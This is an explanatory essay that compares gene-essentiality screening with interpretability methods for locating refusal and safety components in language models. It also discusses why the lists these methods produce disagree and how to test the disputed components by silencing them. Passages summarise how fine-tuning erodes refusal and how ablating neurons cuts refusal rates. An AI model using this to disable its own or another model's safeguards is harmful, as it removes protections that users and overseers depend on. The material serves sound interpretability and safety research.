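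*Combined gene essentiality scoring improves the prediction of cancer dependency maps* (Wang, Malyutina and colleagues, 2019) compares the CRISPR and shRNA scores of about 16,500 genes in each of 42 cancer cell lines. The correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.07, reached at most 0.23, and was negative in 17 of the lines. Both methods still picked up some real signal, since on average each gave stronger scores to housekeeping genes, which carry out basic functions in almost every cell.

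Some of the disagreement appears to come from cells reacting to the screening method itself. Housekeeping genes that mattered more in CRISPR screens were often involved in copying and repairing DNA, as expected if the method works by damaging DNA. Those that mattered more in shRNA screens were often involved in immune signalling, and researchers already knew that similar RNA molecules can provoke an immune response.

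Averaging the two scores helped little. The simple average had a 0.59 probability of ranking a randomly chosen housekeeping gene above a randomly chosen non-essential one, where chance is 0.5. Wang and colleagues reached 0.91 with a combined score that also used each gene's activity, mutations and number of copies. But housekeeping genes are active in most cells, so a score that includes gene activity has a built-in advantage on this test.

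Newer methods agree better, though far from completely. CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) uses a version of Cas9 that cannot cut. It sits near the start of a gene and silences it. Usluer, Hallast and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized whole-genome CRISPR interference screens identify ARID1A-dependent growth regulators*, compared it with ordinary CRISPR in human stem cells. CRISPR identified 2,292 essential genes and CRISPRi identified 2,159, with 1,143 on both lists:

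Jaccard = 1,143 / (2,292 + 2,159 − 1,143) = 1,143 / 3,308 = 0.35.

The CRISPR screen covered about 18,000 genes. If CRISPRi covered the same ones, random lists of these lengths would share about 275 genes, and kappa for the actual lists would be about 0.45. The two methods agree more than chance would predict, but each missed about half of what the other found.

Unstable results from CRISPRi do not explain most of the gap. When Usluer and colleagues ran CRISPRi in two versions of the stem cells, one grown from a single cell and one from a mixed population, 75% of the genes on either version's list were on both lists. Scores from the two versions had a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.42 between CRISPRi and CRISPR. However, the CRISPR and CRISPRi screens used different sets of guides and differed in other details, so the perturbation method may not explain all of the remaining difference.

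CRISPRi ranked a known essential gene above a known non-essential one with probability 0.98, and CRISPR did so with probability 0.95. Two methods can therefore be almost perfect on established cases and still disagree about half of their findings. Finding the obvious safety components in a language model would likewise be weak evidence that a method is right about the disputed ones.

Usluer and colleagues traced some of the differences to specific side effects. CRISPR cuts DNA, which harms stem cells whatever the target, and guides that cut in several places killed more of them. CRISPRi avoids this damage but can silence a neighbouring gene. When two genes started within 1,000 DNA letters of each other, their CRISPRi scores had a correlation of 0.61, while their CRISPR scores showed no such link. In one experiment, the CRISPRi hits included both *TRIP13*, which has a known role in cell division,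 and *BRD9*, which starts 80 letters away. *BRD9* was not a hit with CRISPR, so CRISPRi probably silenced it by accident.

### Compensation or a faulty reagent

Researchers commonly find genes whose knockdown causes severe defects but whose knockout causes almost none. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, review the two main explanations. The knockdown may be misleading because the substance used for it is toxic or affects other genes, or the knockout may be misleading because the animal compensates for the missing gene by making more of a similar protein.

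Experiments on the zebrafish gene *egfl7* show how researchers can tell compensation from off-target damage. Knocking the gene down severely damaged developing blood vessels, but most fish with a mutated *egfl7* looked normal. The researchers then gave the knockdown substance to the mutants. If it harmed vessels by acting on some other gene, it should have harmed the mutants too. It caused few or no defects in them, so the damage in normal fish must have come from losing *egfl7*. The mutants also produced more of some related proteins, which the knockdown fish did not, so compensation was the better explanation for why the mutants looked normal.

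Compensation can depend on the tissue. Cells have three cyclin D genes, which help them divide. In several cell lines, knocking down any one slowed division, yet mice born without one had only minor problems. When researchers removed two of the genes, mice expressed the third more, and defects appeared only in tissues where this did not happen. A gene can therefore be important even if mice look normal without it.

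Often, losing the protein triggers the response. For example, the protein RPL22 normally represses a closely related gene, so removing RPL22 makes that gene more active and allows it to compensate. In other cases, the trigger seems to be the damaged gene or its faulty messenger RNA. Mouse cells without β-actin, part of the cell's internal skeleton, made more γ-actin, and restoring β-actin did not reverse this. El-Brolosy and Stainier suggest that such triggers explain why a mutation can cause compensation when a knockdown does not.

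### Joining the two kinds of evidence

The most direct way to connect association with perturbation is to alter the parts of the genome that an association study identifies. Wünnemann, Fotsing Tadjo and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal CRISPR perturbations of GWAS loci associated with coronary artery disease*, did this at or near 1,998 variants in 83 regions linked to the disease. They used CRISPR to cut DNA, silence genes or activate them, and measured six functions of the cells that line blood vessels. They found effects near 42 variants in 26 regions. They retested eight findings individually, and six held up. Because they had favoured findings with strong effects for retesting, the success rate for the rest may be lower.

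A region that showed no effect in the screen may still matter. The screen did not detect *NOS3* or *PECAM1*, two genes with well-known roles in these cells. It also missed a variant near *PLPP3* that may have an effect only when cells are exposed to the force of flowing blood. Although the cuts were close to the variants, Wünnemann and colleagues estimated that only about 10% of the resulting deletions would disrupt the variant itself.

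That imprecision also complicates the positive results. Two of the strongest came from variants inside the gene *DHX38* that don't change its protein. The cuts probably worked by disabling the gene, which would show that *DHX38* matters to these cells but not that either variant causes disease. The region is also close to a signal for LDL cholesterol, which affects the risk of heart disease by another route. Colocalization gave an 80.9% probability that the two signals have different causes and a 19.1% probability that they share one, so cholesterol may still be part of the explanation.

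Most effects appeared with only one combination of CRISPR method and cell function, and results from the three methods were only weakly correlated. Some may be real effects that only a particular method reveals, since activating a gene can show something that cutting it does not. Others may be side effects of the method, as in the stem cells.

Using several guides per target helps with this problem. Alda-Catalinas and colleagues silenced genetic switches in human immune cells, with four guides for each switch, and looked for changes in nearby genes. Of 378 apparent changes, 87 had support from three or four guides, 140 from two, and 151 from only one. They set aside the last group as more likely to be errors. They also reproduced 17 of 26 links between switches and genes that an earlier study had found in leukaemia cells. The other nine may be specific to leukaemia cells, or too small to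 detect in genes with low activity.

#### Counting votes

Another approach is to gather many kinds of evidence and count how many point to the same gene. Aragam, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Discovery and systematic characterization of risk variants and genes*, did this for 279 associations with coronary artery disease, using data from over a million people. Their eight predictors included distance from the variant, links to gene activity, variants that change a protein, and the effects of knockouts in mice. Each predictor had one vote, and they chose the gene with the most votes. The ClinGen rules used in clinical genetics instead score genetic and experimental evidence separately.

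At least two predictors agreed on a gene for 239 of the associations. This gave 220 genes, 123 of them supported by three or more predictors. The method also identified the expected gene in 28 of 30 cases where researchers already knew the answer. But well-studied genes are more likely to be linked to drugs, mouse experiments and known disorders, so the method may do less well on less-studied ones.

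Individual predictors matched the winning gene about 85% of the time, but this figure is partly circular because the same predictors were also used to choose the winner. Agreement between pairs of predictors is more informative. Distance and protein-changing variants both supported the winning gene in 71% of cases, while known single-gene disorders and links to gene activity both supported it in only 35%. Predictors that agree less often may draw on more independent evidence, so they are not necessarily worse.

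Researchers can then use perturbation to decide between candidate genes when the votes are split. One variant lies between two genes, *ABHD2* and *MFGE8*. Earlier methods selected *ABHD2* because it is closer, but a predictor based on the functions of genes across the whole genome ranked *MFGE8* higher. In an experiment that Aragam and colleagues cite, deleting the region around the variant increased the activity of *MFGE8* and left *ABHD2* unchanged. Their own experiment was less conclusive, because deleting a switch near *MYO9B*, the gene their method had selected, reduced the activity of both *MYO9B* and its neighbour *HAUS8* in blood vessel cells.

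#### Tracing the route from gene to trait

Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, used perturbation to explain associations as well as to confirm them. They combined burden tests with Perturb-seq, a method that silences one gene per cell and measures how the activity of the other genes changes. Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease* compares association data alone to a map with a starting point and a destination but no roads, which Perturb-seq supplies.

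The researchers started with the amount of haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein, in each red blood cell. They reasoned that if a gene raises the activity of *HBA1*, which codes for part of haemoglobin, then people with a broken copy of that gene should have less haemoglobin per cell. Of the ten genes with the largest burden effects, seven clearly altered *HBA1* in the Perturb-seq data, all in the predicted direction. This is stronger evidence than overlap between two lists, because the results of the two methods have to match on the direction of an effect as well as its existence.

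They then built a model with several groups of genes that act together. It correctly predicted whether losing a gene would raise or lower haemoglobin for 43 of 59 genes (73%), when guessing would get about half right. It also explained why *SUPT5H* has one of the largest effects. That gene increases haemoglobin in three ways, by promoting its production, holding back cell division, and holding back autophagy (the process by which a cell recycles its own parts).

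Genes that control autophagy had a strong effect on haemoglobin, but breaking the genes whose activity rises and falls with autophagy had no effect on average, perhaps because some can substitute for others. The activity of these genes was still a good sign of what the cell was doing. Similarly, activation contrast can identify a neuron that is active whenever a model refuses, but disabling that neuron may make little difference to refusal.

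What perturbation data can explain also depends on the type of cell. The Perturb-seq data came from leukaemia cells related to developing red blood cells. The data helped to explain red blood cell traits but revealed little about the numbers of two kinds of white blood cell. An intervention on a language model may likewise reveal little about kinds of refusal that its test prompts don't cover.

### How the comparison maps onto a language model

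The table matches each idea from genetics with its nearest equivalent in a language model.

| Genetics | Language model |
|---|---|
| **GWAS and burden tests** | Weight analysis and activation contrast |
| **Neighbouring variants that occur together** | Neurons that are active on the same prompts |
| **A credible set from fine-mapping** | A group of components that the data cannot separate |
| **Colocalization** | Checking whether two methods that agree on a layer also agree on its neurons |
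| **Gene length** | Number of weights in a component |
| **Importance** | Size of a component's effect on refusal |
| **Specificity** | Effect on refusal relative to effects on other abilities |
| **Knockout** | Setting a component to zero |
| **Knockdown or CRISPRi** | Reducing a component's output |
| **Several guides for one gene** | Several kinds of ablation or patching for one component |
| **Type of cell and its conditions** | Prompts, formatting and version of the model |

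The comparison with genetics fails in several places, and some of the differences favour language models. Researchers can change exactly one weight in a network, rerun the same prompt under identical settings, and then restore the original value, so any difference in the output comes from that change. In a cell, a guide RNA may miss its target or cut somewhere else. When an experiment on a network fails, a missed target can't be the reason, although the researchers may still have chosen the wrong prompts or overlooked a backup component.

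GWAS works because hundreds of thousands of people carry different versions of the same genes, but researchers usually have only one set of weights for a model. Running 200 prompts through it is more like observing one person in 200 situations than observing 200 people, so a significant difference between harmful and harmless prompts supports a conclusion only about that model. Chen and colleagues' five training runs are a very small step towards a population of variants. Comparing models from different developers doesn't solve the problem, because people share almost all of their genes, whereas a neuron in one model usually has no exact counterpart in another.

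Genetic associations are also stronger evidence of causation than either way of scoring components. People inherit their variants before their traits develop, so height cannot cause a variant. Activation contrast has no such protection, because a neuron with a high score may only be relaying a signal from an earlier layer. Static weight analysis is even less like a genetic association, because it doesn't measure behaviour.

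The formula for burden tests does not carry over either, because it relies on natural selection keeping harmful variants rare. Anyone comparing two scores for a network has to work out separately which kinds of components each one ranks highly. Compensation also differs, because a cell can respond to a lost gene by making more of another protein, while a network's weights stay fixed unless someone retrains it. Other components can take over only by responding to the changed activations.

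Geneticists can check a new method against hundreds of genes whose roles other experiments have established. Researchers studying language models have no comparable list of confirmed safety components, so they have no independent way to tell which of two conflicting lists is more accurate.

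## Finding the cause of a disagreement

Weight analysis and activation contrast can each produce a list of 100 refusal neurons with only 12 in common, even after a researcher has converted both lists to the same unit, used the same prompts for both, and confirmed that each method reproduces its own list. Five causes can explain the small overlap. Each cause tends to leave particular kinds of component on only one list, and a researcher can usually check for it using existing scores and recordings.

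### Capacity against use

A neuron's output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream when it is active, but whether it is active depends on its inputs. Training can therefore make a neuron almost inactive without changing its weights.

Whether the neuron counts as weight-only or activation-only then depends on which two scores are compared. It would be weight-only if we read neurons' functions from their weights and contrasted prompts in the trained model, because the first method would list it and the second would show little activity. It would be activation-only if we ranked neurons by how much training changed their weights and compared their activity before and after training, because only the second method would list it.

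The best-studied example concerns toxic language rather than refusal. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave an early account of it in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. They trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

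Before this training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the model's activations, which gave them a toxicity direction. They selected the 128 MLP neurons whose output weights aligned most closely with it. These neurons could affect the output, since subtracting the output weights of just one of them from the last layer's residual stream lowered the toxicity score to 0.305.

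DPO barely changed these weights. Throughout the model, the cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, stayed above 0.99. But the toxic neurons became less active. Lee, Bai and colleagues traced this drop to many tiny weight changes in earlier layers, which together shifted the residual stream so that it activated those neurons less.

DPO's tiny changes moved most of the earlier neurons' output weights in the direction opposite to the final shift. But an inactive neuron in GPT-2 usually outputs a small negative number instead of 0, and multiplying by that negative number reversed the direction of the change. If an output weight changes by −0.01 and the neuron's activation is −0.1, the neuron adds an extra 0.001. That is negligible alone, but 10,000 such neurons together add 10, and none of them would stand out in a ranking by weight change.

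#### How much the toxic neurons explain

Later researchers agreed that the toxic neurons survive training but found that reducing their activity explains only part of the improvement. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) put that part at 31.8%. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested four models by patching. In each original model, they fixed the activations of 256 toxic neurons at their average values after DPO, then measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced.

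They repeated the test with every MLP neuron whose contribution to toxicity had fallen, a much larger set. The table gives toxicity scores, with each patch's share of DPO's effect in brackets. The shares for the larger set are calculated from the scores.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Larger set patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 medium** | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (23.9%) | 0.139 (121%) |
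| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (3.1%) | 0.278 (85%) |
| **Gemma-2-2B** | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.260 (94%) |
| **Mistral-7B** | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (16.5%) | 0.138 (117%) |

To find the larger set, Yang and colleagues measured how far each neuron's output moved away from the toxicity direction. Because the output weights hardly change, this is approximately

reduction in toxicity = (activation before − activation after) × alignment,

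where alignment is positive if the neuron's output weights point towards toxicity and negative if they point away. A neuron with an alignment of 0.2 whose activation falls from 1 to 0.9 contributes a reduction of 0.02. So does a neuron with an alignment of −0.2 whose activation rises from −0.3 to −0.2. The researchers sorted the neurons into four groups, according to the sign of the alignment and the sign of the activation before training, and all four groups contributed.

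The larger set's size and selection help explain its success. It contains 52% to 58% of all MLP neurons, and it leaves out every neuron that moved towards toxicity, which is probably why patching it sometimes outperformed DPO. The result is good evidence that the effect is widely distributed, but it does not show which particular neurons are responsible.

When an effect is spread across many neurons, short lists of them are unreliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the larger set has about 240,000 neurons, most of which changed only slightly. Two methods that each select 100 of these could easily have almost none in common, even if every neuron on both lists contributed to the effect.

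Refusal may be less widely distributed. In the test by Chen, Wang and colleagues, patching 3% to 6% of the neurons recovered most of the effect of safety training. The training method may also matter. DPO penalises a model for departing from its original behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that this penalty keeps the weight changes small, as do Yang and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty and may produce larger, more local changes.

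The easiest check is to compare each disputed neuron's weights and activity before and after training, using the same text for both models. Similar weights with very different activity suggest that training changed how the model uses the neuron. A second check is to calculate how much of the total activity change the whole list of neurons accounts for. If the share is tiny, the list's cutoff is probably arbitrary.

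### Upstream change

A neuron whose weights have not changed can behave differently only because its inputs have. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, separate the two sources of change. If a layer multiplies its inputs h by its weights W and applies an output rule f, then for small changes

change in output ≈ slope of f × (W × change in h + change in W × h).

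The first product is the change in output when the old weights receive the new inputs, and the second is the change when the new weights receive the old inputs.

The invented neuron described above has weights of 3 and −2 and a constant of −1, and it outputs 1 when a harmful request gives it inputs of 1 and 0.5. Suppose safety training raises its first weight to 3.1 and its first input to 1.4. Its output becomes 3.1 × 1.4 − 1 − 1 = 2.34, a rise of 1.34. The new input accounts for 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 of the rise and the new weight for 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The remaining 0.04 comes from the two changes acting together, which the formula leaves out. An activation contrast would give this neuron a high score, although about 90% of the change came from earlier in the model.

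Peng and colleagues use the formula to argue that protecting a model's weights during fine-tuning is not enough, because its activations can still shift. This is true of any single layer, but if the prompt stays the same, a layer's inputs can change only if weights earlier in the model have changed. Those weight changes may be spread too thinly to show up in a weight list, as they are in GPT-2.

When upstream change causes the disagreement, the activation-only components are usually in later layers than the weight-only ones. Training can change an early neuron's output weights without affecting its own activation, which makes it weight-only. Later neurons in the same pathway that respond to its new output are then activation-only.

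To check whether a disputed neuron's activity changed because of something upstream, a researcher can record the neuron's inputs in both models and calculate how it would respond to the new inputs with its original weights. If this reproduces most of the change in activity, the cause is upstream. The calculation takes very little computing and does not alter either model.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, offer a more thorough test that does alter the model. They copy one component's weights from a trained model into its base model, and in a separate run copy only that component's activity. For each swap they calculate

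effect = (score after the swap − base model's score) / (trained model's score − base model's score).

Sun, Zhang and colleagues copy either a component's activity or its weights, then score how closely the residual stream lines up with a direction associated with the trained ability. If copying a component's activity has an effect of 0.6 but copying its weights has an effect of only 0.05, the component is mostly passing on a signal. They tested this on instruction following, not refusal, and found that early components tended to carry the ability in their own weights, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered and relayed it. The test can miss some changes in attention because it copies only some of each head's weights.

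#### The same contrast in base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning can almost completely change which neurons an activation contrast selects. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026) ranked MLP neurons by their mean difference in activation between harmful and harmless prompts. It did this for the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model, and compared the top 200 neurons for two small models.

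The base and tuned versions both had most of these neurons in late layers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the last three of 16 layers contained 82% of the base model's list and 87% of the tuned model's, but the two lists shared 17 neurons, or 8.5%. Random lists concentrated in the same layers would share about one, so the overlap is above chance but small. In Qwen2.5-3B, the two lists shared 28 neurons, or 14%.

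These figures don't show that safety training in particular replaced the neurons, because the lists for naming capital cities also changed greatly, sharing 29 neurons in Llama and 58 in Qwen. Herring and colleagues appear to have used only eight harmful and eight harmless prompts for these lists, and they do not report how much a list changes with different prompts. Some of the apparent replacement could therefore be noise.

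Silencing the selected neurons cut refusals by more than half in six of eight instruction-tuned models. Herring and colleagues report no meaningful change in refusals from doing the same in base models. They conclude that base models already distinguish between the prompts, and that fine-tuning gives this distinction a new role in refusal. The evidence from base models is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because six of the eight refused fewer than 15% of the requests even before the neurons were silenced. In Qwen2.5-72B, the base model that refused most often, silencing them cut the refusal rate from 35% to 21%.

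The comparison does not establish why a neuron is on the list only after tuning. Its own weights or its inputs may have changed. Calculating the neuron's activation from its old weights and new inputs would distinguish these two causes.

### Shared machinery

Refusal draws on some ordinary abilities, and the components behind them can appear on either list without appearing on the other. If SNIP lists a shared neuron that is equally active on all prompts, that neuron is weight-only. If the weight method excludes neurons that matter for general ability, a shared neuron that happens to be more active on harmful prompts is activation-only.

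Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions that serve only safety. They calculated how the weights of five Llama and Qwen models had changed from the base versions through either ordinary alignment or fine-tuning on safe answers alone. They then trained the resulting models further on 20,000 maths problems (the useful update) or 4,000 harmful exchanges (the harmful update).

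SVD gave them the dominant directions of each weight change. To compare two sets of directions, they calculated

overlap = sum of squared cosines between the sets / number of directions in the smaller set.

The overlap is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if the larger set covers every direction in the smaller. For random sets, the expected overlap is the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions. For example, two random sets of 10 directions in a 100-dimensional space would overlap by 0.1 on average. If the two sets shared three directions and the rest were at right angles, they would overlap by 0.3.

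If safety had its own directions, harmful training should disturb the same ones that alignment had changed. But in the aligned models, the useful and harmful updates overlapped most. In the models fine-tuned only on safe answers, the useful and safety updates overlapped most, and much more than the harmful and safety updates did. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance.

The dominant directions also affected both kinds of behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of an update that lay along them and compared it with an equally large part along random directions. The part along the dominant directions improved maths more after useful training and increased harmfulness more after harmful training. When they trained models on a mixture of maths and harmful examples and then removed this part of the update, maths ability and harmfulness both fell. Almost any training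 seems to have a large effect in these directions.

Activations gave a similar result. The researchers compared 5,000 maths prompts with two harmful collections of the same size. The harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable from general learning. Their evidence is strong for the dominant directions of a weight change but weaker for small sets of components, which may account for very little of the change's total size. Orgad and colleagues, for example, greatly reduced harmful answers by deleting a tiny fraction of a model's weights. A model's largest changes can therefore be general even if a few of its weights are fairly specific.

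To look for shared machinery, a researcher can check each disputed component's safety score before the subtraction, its average activity on each set of prompts, and the difference between those averages. A high safety score that the subtraction removed, or high activity on both sets, suggests that the component is shared. The components on which the two methods agree need the same check.

### Detection against refusal

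A language model can use different components to recognise a harmful request and to write a refusal. An activation contrast at the end of the prompt tends to find the components used to recognise harm, while a weight score calculated from refusals tends to find those used to write the answer.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) gave causal evidence for the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Adding a harmfulness direction to a model's activations could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding a refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing whether it judged the instruction harmful.

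Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tracked harm and refusal directions through the layers of Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They calculated the harm direction from harmful prompts and matched harmless ones, and the refusal direction from the difference in activations between responses that refused and responses that complied. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every layer, with a cosine between -0.10 and 0.10.

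The two signals were also strongest at different layers. Refused and answered requests differed most along the harm direction at layer 9 of 19. The activation difference between refusing and complying grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Some of that growth is probably unrelated to refusal, because activations in layer 18 are unusually large anyway.

Kompella and Mahajan then added the harm direction once, at layer 10, and tracked its effect through the later layers. At each layer they used a logit lens, which converts the residual stream into probabilities for the next word. The table shows the change in the log-probability of a refusal word.

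| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Change after adding the harm direction** | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

At layer 10 the refusal word became about 5.5 times as likely, but at the output it was less likely than before. When the researchers added the direction again at every step as the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered. A random direction of the same size made it refuse in about 13% of cases, and the harm direction made it refuse only 4% of harmless requests.

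Harm detection can therefore cause refusal in this model, but its influence has to build up as the model writes. Researchers who test only the next word could wrongly dismiss a component that detects harm. Kompella and Mahajan tested this build-up only in Sarvam-30B, and it may work differently in models that do not write out their reasoning. The 65% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 78%.

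#### When detection survives but refusal fails

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse less often while leaving its internal signs of refusal largely intact. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from nearly 0% to as much as 85.7%.

The researchers first looked for the change in the weights, using gradients to measure how strongly small weight changes could affect the probability of a refusal. This is a data-dependent weight score. In the last layer's MLP output matrix, this sensitivity rose to 11.2 times its earlier level, while the sensitivity of correct answers in a comparison model trained on science questions rose to only 1.2 times.

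They then used a logit lens on harmful prompts. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher. An activation contrast could still find the refusal signal, while the weight score pointed to the late layers, where compliant words outscored refusal words.

Guo and colleagues also copied the residual stream between the two models, one layer at a time, and identified the final layer as the main causal site. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the residual stream after the final layer almost completely determines the next word, so copying it will nearly always copy the other model's choice.

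DarkIdol may be a similar case. It still separated harmful from harmless prompts but hardly ever refused. Messenger suggests that DarkIdol's training may have changed only the last stages of processing, but the training method is not public.

The easiest check for this cause is to group the existing recordings by the model's response as well as by the type of prompt. If a neuron's activation averages 4 on harmful requests whether the model refuses or answers, the neuron probably helps to detect harm. If it averages 4 on refused requests and 0 on answered ones, the neuron is more closely tied to the refusal itself. A model that refuses almost every harmful request may provide too few answered ones for this comparison, but harmless requests that it wrongly refuses can also help separate harm detection from refusal.

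### Outdated maps

A list of components describes one version of a model, and further training can make it wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. Their components were whole weight matrices. For each connection between two matrices, they measured how much interfering with it changed the model's output. They then calculated

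circuit distance = sum of |connection's effect before − its effect after|.

If one connection's effect falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, before the scaling the researchers used to compare tasks. The total effect has not changed, but the task now relies on a different connection. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving MLPs, and the changes were considerable even on tasks the model could already do well.

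This change matters for anyone who uses a list to decide which components to train. Chen, Chen and colleagues located 800 components for arithmetic, trained only those, and compared the results with training 800 random components. Both approaches worked better than training the whole model, but training the located components was not substantially better than training the random ones, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer components.

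They then fine-tuned a copy of the model, located the important components in that copy, and used the new list to train the original. This worked better, which is good evidence that the original list failed because it was out of date. The method isn't practical, because it requires doing the training first.

Older lists of components may stay valid longer for factual knowledge, which depends more on MLPs. When the researchers trained a model to forget hazardous biology, the located components scored slightly higher for forgetting than random ones (0.736 versus 0.716).

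None of these tasks involved refusal. The closest evidence is from Guo and colleagues, who found that 100 ordinary examples were enough to change which weights refusal was most sensitive to. The largest change they report was in an MLP, so attention may not always change most.

If one list came from an older version of the model, it can leave unmatched components in both disputed cells. The outdated list can still look reliable because each method reproduces its own list on its own version of the model. The researcher can check for this by comparing the checksums of the two weight files. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If the checksums differ, the researcher should recalculate the older list before investigating anything else.

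### Errors and different questions

An outdated map is an error if the researcher presents both lists as descriptions of the current model. Mismatched units and unintended differences in prompts are also errors, and correcting them may remove the disagreement.

Weight analysis shows what a neuron can do, while activation contrast shows what it does on the prompts tested. When the methods disagree for this reason, both are usually correct. Detecting a harmful request and refusing it are likewise separate functions, and a full account of refusal should include the components for both.

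Whether upstream change or shared machinery makes a result wrong depends on what the researcher claims. A neuron flagged only by activation contrast may carry the refusal signal, but it is a mistake to say that safety training stored refusal in that neuron's weights. A shared component may be important to refusal without being specific to it, so leaving it out is an error only in a list of everything refusal needs.

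Several causes can operate at once. In GPT-2, the toxic neurons kept their weights and became less active because of changes upstream. None of the checks in the table can rule out a backup component.

| Cause | Sign | Cheapest check | Error or two correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capacity against use** | Weights are similar before and after training, but activity differs | Compare each neuron's weights and activity in both models on the same text | Two correct answers |
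| **Upstream change** | Activation-only components are in later layers than weight-only ones | Calculate what the old weights do with the new inputs | Error only if the claim is about where training stored the behaviour |
| **Shared machinery** | Components leave a list when a method subtracts general ability or harmless activity | Look at the safety score before subtraction and the average activity on each set of prompts | Two correct answers if one list is meant to show importance and the other specificity |
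| **Detection against refusal** | Activation-only components follow harmfulness, while weight-only ones affect the response | Group the recordings by whether the model refused or answered | Two correct answers |
| **Outdated map** | Each method reproduces its own list, but the lists come from different versions of the model | Compare the checksums of the weight files | Error |

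## Testing disputed components by intervention

The checks described so far can suggest why two methods disagree. To find out whether refusal depends on the disputed components, researchers silence them and count how many harmful requests the model still refuses. They use the altered copy of the model only to measure what each group of components contributes.

### Silencing the four cells

In the invented model with 10,000 neurons, a weight method and an activation method each listed 100 neurons, and 12 neurons were on both lists. That leaves 88 weight-only neurons, 88 activation-only neurons and 9,812 on neither list. The researcher silences each group in turn, restoring it before silencing the next, and uses the same harmful prompts throughout. Silencing all 9,812 unlisted neurons would destroy the model, so the researcher silences random samples of them instead. A sample that matches the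 group under test in size, layers and weight magnitudes also serves as the matched control.

The test prompts should come from a different source than the prompts used to compute the scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched for neurons that make models refuse when an image is harmful, and confirmed only one in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Silencing it cut refusals by 40 percentage points on held-out images from the same collections but did not reduce them on a separate benchmark. The model also has to refuse often enough for a drop to be detectable. The search found no such neurons in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, but that model refused only 5.7% of the image prompts to begin with.

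Counting stock phrases such as "I cannot" is a poor way to measure refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that in some models, silencing the neurons mostly removed the phrases, and the model still refused in other words. Judging the whole response avoids this mistake. The researcher also needs to measure refusals of harmless requests and accuracy on ordinary tasks, to check that any effect is specific to safety.

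Suppose the experiment gives these results:

| Neurons silenced | Number | Refusal rate | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 92% | – |
| **Agreed** | 12 | 71% | 21 |
| **Weight-only** | 88 | 90% | 2 |
| **Activation-only** | 88 | 89% | 3 |
| **Both disputed groups** | 176 | 64% | 28 |
| **Matched controls** | 12, 88 or 176 | 91–93% | 1 at most |

Someone who stopped after the separate tests would conclude that the agreed neurons matter and the disputed ones barely do. Silencing both disputed groups together shows otherwise:

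interaction = joint loss − sum of separate losses = 28 − (2 + 3) = 23 points.

An interaction near zero would mean that the two groups contribute independently. A negative interaction would suggest that they lie on the same pathway, so that silencing either group is enough to break it. The large positive interaction here indicates that each group can compensate for the other, because the model keeps its safety behaviour when either group is silenced alone but loses it when both are.

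Percentages can exaggerate an interaction because small effects barely change a rate near 100%, so odds are a fairer check. At baseline the odds of refusal are 92 to 8, or 11.5 to 1. Silencing the weight-only neurons divides the odds by 1.28, and silencing the activation-only neurons divides them by 1.42. If the two effects combined without interacting, silencing both groups would divide the odds by 1.82 and leave refusal at about 86%. The measured rate is 64%, so the backup between the two groups is not an artifact of using percentages.

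The separate losses of 2 and 3 points are much less certain than the loss of 28 points, which is too large to be mostly chance. With 500 prompts, a rate near 90% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.6 points. Using the same prompts each time makes the comparison more precise, but the two smaller losses could still be mostly chance.

### Zeroing, mean replacement and patching

Researchers can silence a neuron in several ways, and the choice can favour one of the two lists. For example, one neuron's activation might average 4 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones, while another's averages 6 on both. Zeroing sets both neurons to 0. Mean replacement sets each neuron to its average on harmless prompts, so the first drops from 4 to 0 and the second stays at 6. Patching replaces the neuron's value with its value from a single run, such as a run on a matched harmless question, instead of an average.

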